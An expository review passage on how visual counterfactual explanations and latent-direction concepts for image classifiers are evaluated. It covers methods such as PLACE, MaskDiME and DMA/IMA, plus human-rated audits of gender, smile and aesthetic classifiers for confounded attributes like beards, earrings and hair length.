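Newer methods make more realistic pictures, but their evaluations have changed less. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) remarks that researchers have studied how to evaluate heatmaps and similar explanations much more than how to evaluate visual counterfactuals. In one example, a classifier no longer classifies a person as blond after an edit that darkens the hair, or after one that adds a beard. The second edit would reveal a surprising dependence on beards if it left the hair colour unchanged.

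In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) presented PLACE, a method that changes an image's latent code until the classifier's decision flips. PLACE keeps the new code close to the original and makes it as probable as possible for the target class, using a normalizing flow to calculate that probability. They compared PLACE with two older methods on a smile classifier. In the table, perceptual distance compares each altered face with its original, and FID compares the altered faces as a group with real ones. Lower is better for both.

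| Method | Flipped | Perceptual distance | FID | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | 100% | 0.21 | 124 | −1,951 |
| CLARITY | 100% | 0.24 | 105 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 100% | 0.95 | 443 | −1,909 |

REVISE flipped every decision and had the most probable codes, but its pictures were by far the least realistic and the furthest from the originals. A method can evidently flip every decision and still give very poor explanations. The evaluation also covered distance in the latent space and computing time, but none of its metrics measured whether removing a smile from a face also removed the lipstick.

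Rewarding probable codes may even encourage such changes. Suppose hair length and beard thickness have a correlation of −0.5 in the target class, and an edit lengthens the hair by one unit from the average. The most probable face with that hair has a beard half a unit thinner than average. A method that maximises probability will therefore thin the beard, even if the beard doesn't affect the classifier's output, unless the distance penalty is strong enough to prevent it.

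Oueslati and colleagues face the same trade-off because they want their edits to respect the correlations between features. Their main results are flip rates and closeness to the original. Closeness limits how much an edit changes the image but doesn't identify what changed. A small beard and a slight change of lighting might be equally far from the original, but they would lead to very different explanations.

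Several diffusion methods restrict where the image can change. Oueslati and colleagues compute a mask from gradients while the model removes noise, and confine the edit to the most relevant regions. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also adapt the editable region to what matters for the decision, and report that their method runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline. *FiRe* (2026) notes that adaptive masks are useful because a fixed region may not follow the evidence as it changes during the edit.

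Masks should prevent some false attributions. If a classifier responds only to the mouth, a good mask will stop the edit from adding earrings or changing the background. A mask can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels, such as a smile and lipstick. It also can't separate hair from beard when the classifier uses both, because the mask will then include both regions.

In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) seek separate directions more directly. They split an image's embedding from a pretrained network such as CLIP into components, change one, and use a diffusion model to draw the result. If attribute labels are available, they rotate the components to match them. Otherwise they use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They point out that these directions are not guaranteed to be meaningful concepts.

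To explain a classifier, they approximate it with a linear score and move along each component exactly far enough to reverse the sign of that score. If **w** holds the weights, **z** is the embedding and **v** is the component's direction, the change is

−2(**w** · **z**) / (**w** · **v**) × **v**.

The step is longer for components with smaller effects, so every component with any effect flips the linear score. The flip therefore does not show which components matter most.

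With the score 2z₁ and the axes of *G*′, a portrait that starts with a score of 1 would give two counterfactual images. Both have hair shorter by 1, but the beard is thicker by 0.75 in one and thinner by 1.33 in the other. Either image alone would mislead, but anyone who compared them would notice that only the hair changed the same way. This is a good argument for showing several counterfactuals, even when the directions behind them are entangled.

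Bender and Morik's three main measurements are speed, flips confirmed by a second classifier, and "gain". The second classifier is trained from scratch to copy the original's decision strategy, so that invisible patterns that exploit the original's particular weights won't flip its prediction too. This check can't detect a visible side effect that influences both classifiers.

Gain comes closer to measuring separation. The researchers train a classifier on data with a misleading correlation, retrain it with counterfactual images, and measure how much of its accuracy shortfall disappears. They average accuracy over groups, including those in which the correlation is reversed. In one data set, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background matched the answer in 98% of the training images. The label-based version of their method achieved a gain of 82.6%, and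 the version without labels achieved 75.7%. Edits that always changed the square and the background together would be unlikely to help this much. ACE, the diffusion method that drew patches on women's chins, achieved 0%.

The success is less general than it looks because the embedding for this data set came from a network trained on the true values of all four factors, so even the version without labels started from a representation learned with labels. Gain also depends on the retraining procedure, so it is at best an indirect measure of what the edits changed.

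Goldwasser and Hooker come closest to measuring every change, though their 2025 experiments used StyleGAN3 instead of a diffusion model or a flow. They move a face's style code along the classifier's gradient until the classifier's output reaches a target. Each picture comes with change scores for a list of attributes, and a separate predictor computes the score for each attribute. They left some attributes off the list, including age, gender and smiling, to concentrate on concrete facial features. If an edit meant to explain an attractiveness classifier also makes the face younger, this can show up in the scores only through other attributes, such as grey hair.

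In one example they also publish, their method removed a person's hair below the ears to change a gender classifier's output, and left most of the face as it was. CelebA's list of labels doesn't include hair length, so the scores omitted the most obvious change in the picture.

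## Tests of explanations against known or human-rated factors

Researchers need an independent record of what changed to check whether a direction changes the factor it is named after. They have obtained such records by using images whose factors they set themselves and by asking people to rate the images.

### Directions inside a fixed network

Leemann and colleagues used known factors to study the embedding of a trained network, such as a classifier. An embedding is the list of numbers the network computes from an image shortly before its final output. Explanations built on embeddings resemble latent-direction explanations but don't need a generator. They consist of directions in the embedding, called concepts, and a measure of how much each one contributes to the classifier's score.

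Suppose the embedding is *e* = *Dz*, where *z* holds the true factors and *D* is an unknown invertible matrix. The task is to find a matrix *M* such that *Me* gives the true factors, up to their order and scale. This is much easier than the problem in the impossibility theorem, because the factors can be mixed only linearly. The theorems assume that the network has already undone the nonlinear part of the image's formation.

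PCA's guarantees require uncorrelated factors of unequal strength along perpendicular directions, while ICA's require independent factors, at most one of which is normally distributed. Leemann and colleagues proposed two methods that assume nothing about how the factors are distributed. Both methods examine which pixels affect the embedding.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that no two factors change the same pixels. In the earlier examples with hair length z₁ and beard thickness z₂, the embedding *e* = *Az* has coordinates e₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and e₂ = −0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂, and each responds to pixels in both the hair and the beard. The combination 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ equals z₁ and responds only to the hair. Any direction that mixes the factors responds to both regions, so it overlaps with every other direction. Hair and beard are therefore the only pair of directions without overlap, and in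 theory a single portrait is enough to find them.

The proof also requires a "faithful" encoder, which keeps the factors linearly recoverable and is unaffected by any image change that the factors could not produce. Real classifiers often fail the second condition, since pixel changes too small to notice can alter their output.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) needs only the assumption that Gresele and colleagues made for generators, that effects are orthogonal. It looks for directions with perpendicular gradients, where a gradient lists how strongly a direction responds to each pixel. One portrait isn't enough because, as with the columns of a generator, mixtures of hair and beard also have perpendicular gradients when the hair and beard gradients are equally long. A second portrait in which only the hair gradient is twice as long rules those mixtures out. If both gradients were twice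 as long, the second portrait would add no information. The theorem therefore requires two images between which the gradients' lengths change by different proportions.

In practice, Leemann and colleagues find *M* by gradient descent over many images. They scale each concept's gradient to length one and penalise the inner products between concepts. For DMA they take absolute values first, so positive and negative responses in shared pixels can't cancel.

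### How well the directions matched known factors

The first tests, from 2022, used artificial pictures and embeddings that Leemann and colleagues calculated to fit the theory. In one set, three bars changed brightness and a fourth moved up and down. The factors never shared a pixel, but their gradients always had the same length. As predicted, DMA recovered the factors perfectly and IMA failed. In another set, a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position, so the factors overlapped, and only IMA succeeded. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the methods work on a trained network.

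They then trained four kinds of VAE on versions of Shapes3D in which two factors were correlated, using three different pairs of factors. DMA gave directions with higher DCI scores than the VAE's own axes in 11 of the 12 cases. The average improvement over all 12 was about 9%, and the largest was 29%, from 0.50 to 0.64. In the remaining case, DMA lowered the score of a FactorVAE from 0.71 to 0.56. PCA, which GANSpace uses to find directions in StyleGAN, lowered the score in every case.

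The most relevant test for explanations used a classifier that sorted Shapes3D scenes into eight classes based on the object's colour, the wall's colour, the shape and the orientation. Its embedding had six coordinates, as many as the data set has factors. Leemann and colleagues varied how strongly the floor colour correlated with the wall colour. In the table, *s* is the typical difference between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller *s* means a stronger correlation. At *s* = 0.1, the correlation is above 0.9.

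| Directions | No correlation | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.15 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | **0.652** | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | **0.392** | **0.411** | **0.435** |

Without correlation, ICA easily scored highest because the factors were independent and the embedding values were far from normally distributed, as ICA requires. The values were distributed this way because training a classifier pushes the embeddings of each class into a cluster. When the two colours were correlated, the factors were no longer independent, and ICA's score fell by more than half. DMA doesn't assume independence, so its score hardly changed.

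The reversal is therefore due mainly to ICA's collapse. ICA partly recovers at *s* = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues suggest this is because the two colours have become so similar that they act almost as one factor, which again leaves a set of nearly independent factors. DMA leads by only 0.026 there, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02 over five seeds. Its lead of about 0.10 at *s* = 0.15 is much more convincing.

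None of the scores with correlated colours is good. With six factors, a direction equally related to two of them has a DCI disentanglement score of 0.61, and one equally related to three scores 0.39. One likely reason for the low scores is that the classes didn't depend on floor colour or object size, so the classifier had little need to keep either in its embedding. No choice of *M* can recover a factor missing from the embedding.

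These scores also apply only to the directions, not to the explanations built from them. Leemann and colleagues could have checked whether an explanation wrongly gave weight to the floor colour, since the rule for the classes was known. They left the effect of better concepts on explanations to future work.

Their last experiment used photographs of birds and a classifier with a 512-dimensional embedding. Because the photographs have no list of true factors, the experiment compared 30 discovered concepts with human-annotated attributes. One DMA concept ranked white birds at one end and black birds at the other, and it correlated well with the annotation "primary color: white". But many white birds are gulls and terns, often photographed near water. A direction that combined white feathers with a watery background could also correlate well with that annotation. Labeling that direction "white"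 in an explanation would then be misleading.

Without true factors, one can still check whether a method finds the same concepts twice. Researchers have tested this on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a weighted sum of a few features from a long learned list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two of them shared 42% of their features on a small language model, and only 30% on a larger one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but roughly 10% of features almost never did. These unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, so the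 runs apparently found the same subspace but different axes within it, like *G* and *G*′. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), two standard autoencoders trained on the image model DINOv2 shared only 52% of the features that either one used for a given image patch, and a modified design raised this to 59%. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should make such consistency a priority. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because different runs could also produce the same wrong mixture.

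### Half a million ratings of generated faces

For faces, the nearest substitute for known factors is human judgement. Balakrishnan and colleagues built their 2020 audit of gender classifiers around it:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and had people rate each for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smiling, and for how fake it looked.
2. They fitted a direction to the ratings of each attribute. They avoided using a trained classifier for the labels because its own biases could have leaked into the directions.
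3. They made each direction perpendicular to the directions of all the other attributes. This is the same kind of subtraction as in InterFaceGAN's conditional manipulation.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points they made a set of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance.
5. People rated all 8,000 of these faces on the same scales.

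Five people rated each image on each scale, for a total of 520,000 ratings. The ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours to collect. Raters agreed well, usually choosing the same level or neighbouring ones. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake, faces that fell between the intended categories, and faces of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

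Human ratings serve as the correct answers, so a classifier makes an error when its output differs from how people see the face. The ratings also show what else changed along with the intended attribute.

Shortening the hair made faces look more masculine, but the correction in step 3 largely removed this effect. The correction changed the skin-colour direction little, because that direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others. The side effects described earlier remained: beards on men with longer hair, and earrings (which were not a rated factor) on dark-skinned women.

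### Does skin colour matter to the classifiers?

The audit's most striking result was that changing the skin colour of generated faces had no consistent effect on either of the two gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues had trained. An earlier study of commercial gender classifiers, using photographs of members of parliament, had found the most errors on dark-skinned women, and the two trained classifiers showed the same pattern on a similar set of photographs. When Balakrishnan and colleagues used a regression to predict errors on the generated faces from all the rated attributes, skin colour had a negligible coefficient, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered.

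They attribute the difference to hair length. In the photographs, hair length was correlated with skin colour, and hardly any light-skinned women had short hair. On the generated faces, women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of being male could therefore appear biased against dark-skinned women. An engineer relying on the photographs would add more dark-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the generated faces would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

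The unwanted beards do little to weaken the result for skin colour, because they appeared when men's hair got longer and the design included both hair lengths for both skin colours. People had also rated facial hair, so the regression could control for it. The beards do weaken the result for men's hair, since they probably offset its effect. The regression doesn't fully solve this because it has only one coefficient for hair length, although longer hair should reduce errors on women and increase them on men.

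The earrings are a more serious problem, because they appeared on dark-skinned women, the group in question. For women, the comparison between dark and light skin measures

effect of skin colour + effect of earrings × difference in the share wearing them.

Suppose dark skin really raises the error rate by 3 percentage points, earrings lower it by 10 points, and earrings are 30 percentage points more common on the dark-skinned faces. The measured difference is then 3 − 10 × 0.3 = 0. The two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they could partly cancel without one. The paper doesn't report how many faces gained earrings. If light-skinned women gained them just as often, the comparison would be fair.

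Two other findings do not settle the matter. Skin colour also had no consistent effect among men, who presumably wore earrings less often, but the original concern was about women. Both classifiers gave the same result, but from the same images, which had the same earrings.

The audit is good evidence that hair length accounts for part of the gap in the photographs, but much weaker evidence that skin colour has no effect on errors for women. Rating the existing faces for earrings and repeating the regression would have tested this with little extra work, and Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding such attributes once someone notices them.

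A follow-up, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), applied the same approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human annotations, and three recognition models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since recognising a person is a different task from classifying gender, and race involves more than skin colour.

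### An audit without raters

Denton and colleagues audited a smile classifier without human ratings. Their makeup direction, derived from CelebA's correlated labels, sometimes changed beards and hair as well, and they had no measurements to separate the effects.

In their figures for real photographs of people who weren't smiling, the classifier wrongly reported a smile for 19% of those with heavy makeup and 12% of those without, and for 15% of those without a beard and 11% of those with one. Makeup and the absence of a beard both go with more "smiling" predictions, so if a direction adds makeup and removes beards, either change could raise the score. The photographs can't be used to tell which change is responsible, because makeup and beards rarely occur together in them either.

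The audit supports the more modest conclusion that if the mouth stays the same and the score changes, the classifier must be responding to something other than the mouth. This depends on judging correctly that the mouth didn't change, and even a slight change would matter for a smile classifier. Denton and colleagues looked at randomly generated examples and saw no change in expression, but left a larger test with other people to future work.

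They did describe how such a test could work. For each direction and attribute, people would compare the faces before and after the step and report whether the attribute had changed. If people also rated the size and sign of each change, an auditor could solve for the classifier's weights, as in the earlier example with two equations.

### Do people understand disentangled models better?

Even an accurate direction is of little use if people can't tell what it does. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people understood a model's latent coordinates by giving them a slider for each one. Participants saw a starting image and a target, and had to move the sliders until the two matched closely enough. Those who understood the sliders should manage this quickly, without having to experiment.

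The main study had 195 online participants, 15 per condition. Some worked with dSprites, some with curves that combine a straight line and a wave, and others with handwritten digits. The table covers models with five continuous coordinates or their closest equivalents. For dSprites and the curves, "true factors" means that each slider controlled one factor by design.

| Images | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets reached |
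|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | – | 38% |
| | VAE | – | 40% |
| | InfoGAN | – | 51% |
| | β-TCVAE | – | 62% |
| | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% |

On the shapes and curves, people did better with more disentangled models, and the difference between their results with the plain autoencoder and with the true factors was far too large to be chance. The results for the VAEs were less certain. On the digits, an ordinary VAE was hardly better than a plain autoencoder. The most successful model was trained with the digit labels, and all ten people in a separate interview study found it easier to understand than the plain autoencoder.

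The interviews also include an example of the kind of mixing in *G*′. Two sliders of the VAE for shapes moved the shape diagonally, so moving it straight to the right required both. One participant recognised the pattern but still found it confusing and had to experiment more. With the plain autoencoder, people mostly gave up on understanding the sliders and moved them one at a time while watching the match score.

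Ross and colleagues compared this task with a simpler one in which people saw an image and some examples of what one coordinate does, and had to say whether its value was low, medium or high. The simpler task failed to separate good models from bad. On the curves, people answered one version correctly 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures, since a shape turned by almost a full circle looks the same as an unturned one.

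The slider task used five to ten coordinates, and nobody could do it with the 9,088 style channels of StyleGAN2. People who understand what a slider does to a picture are better placed to understand an explanation that uses it, but the study involved no classifier, so it didn't test whether they reach correct conclusions about one.

### Tests from 2026

Images made with newer editors still need human checks. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent sex of people in photographs with a diffusion model that follows written instructions. They wanted pairs of pictures that differed only in sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jaw shape. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept it if at least three approved. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA passed, and 144 of 632 from another collection of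 faces.

A second panel then checked the surviving pairs. In the CelebA pairs, it found that the sex had changed correctly in 97%. The only other attributes it checked were blond hair, grey hair and smiling, which had stayed the same in 96% of checks on average. The editor tended to remove makeup when it made women look male, and so many pairs had this problem that the researchers allowed changes in makeup. A classifier that responds to makeup could therefore seem to respond to sex.

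Small failures can matter when the effect is small. An ordinary classifier of blond hair changed its answer on 10.3% of the CelebA pairs. If hair colour really changed in about 4% of the pairs, the average rate for the three attributes, those changes could account for a large part of the result. Another classifier, trained to give the same answer for both pictures in a pair, changed its answer on only 2.5%, which is below the 4% average.

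The second classifier did well on the pairs, but on the original photographs its largest gap between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with sex characteristics but not caused by them. A good edit does not change hair length, so a classifier can rely on it heavily and still pass the test. Checking whether a classifier treats men and women equally therefore requires testing hair length as well.

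Another recent audit raises doubts about using generated faces at all. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) studied models that score how attractive or pleasing an image is. Companies use these models, which aren't classifiers, to select training data and rank generated pictures. Xu lightened or darkened the skin pixels directly, rather than using latent directions, and left the rest of each picture unchanged, for 54 generated faces and 210 real ones.

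LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used scorer, appeared to favour darker skin on the generated faces, with a value of −0.211 (negative values mean a preference for darker skin). On the real faces the value was +0.032, a much smaller preference for lighter skin. Both values were statistically significant. The preference also reversed for one of the other three scorers, and the remaining two showed no significant preference in either set.

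On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics mostly gave the original picture the highest score and lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu tested whether this was specific to skin by making the same change in brightness to the rest of the picture. The drop in score was about 0.8 times as large, a difference within the margin of error. The drop therefore seems to be due more to the editing than to the skin colour.

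This doesn't overturn the 2020 result for gender classifiers, which involved different models and a different way of changing skin colour. But that result came entirely from generated faces, and Xu's reversal is a good reason to repeat the experiment on photographs. The comparison with edits outside the skin would also be useful for testing latent-direction explanations. If a "longer hair" direction changes a classifier's score no more than an equally visible edit that leaves the hair alone, the effect may have little to do with hair.
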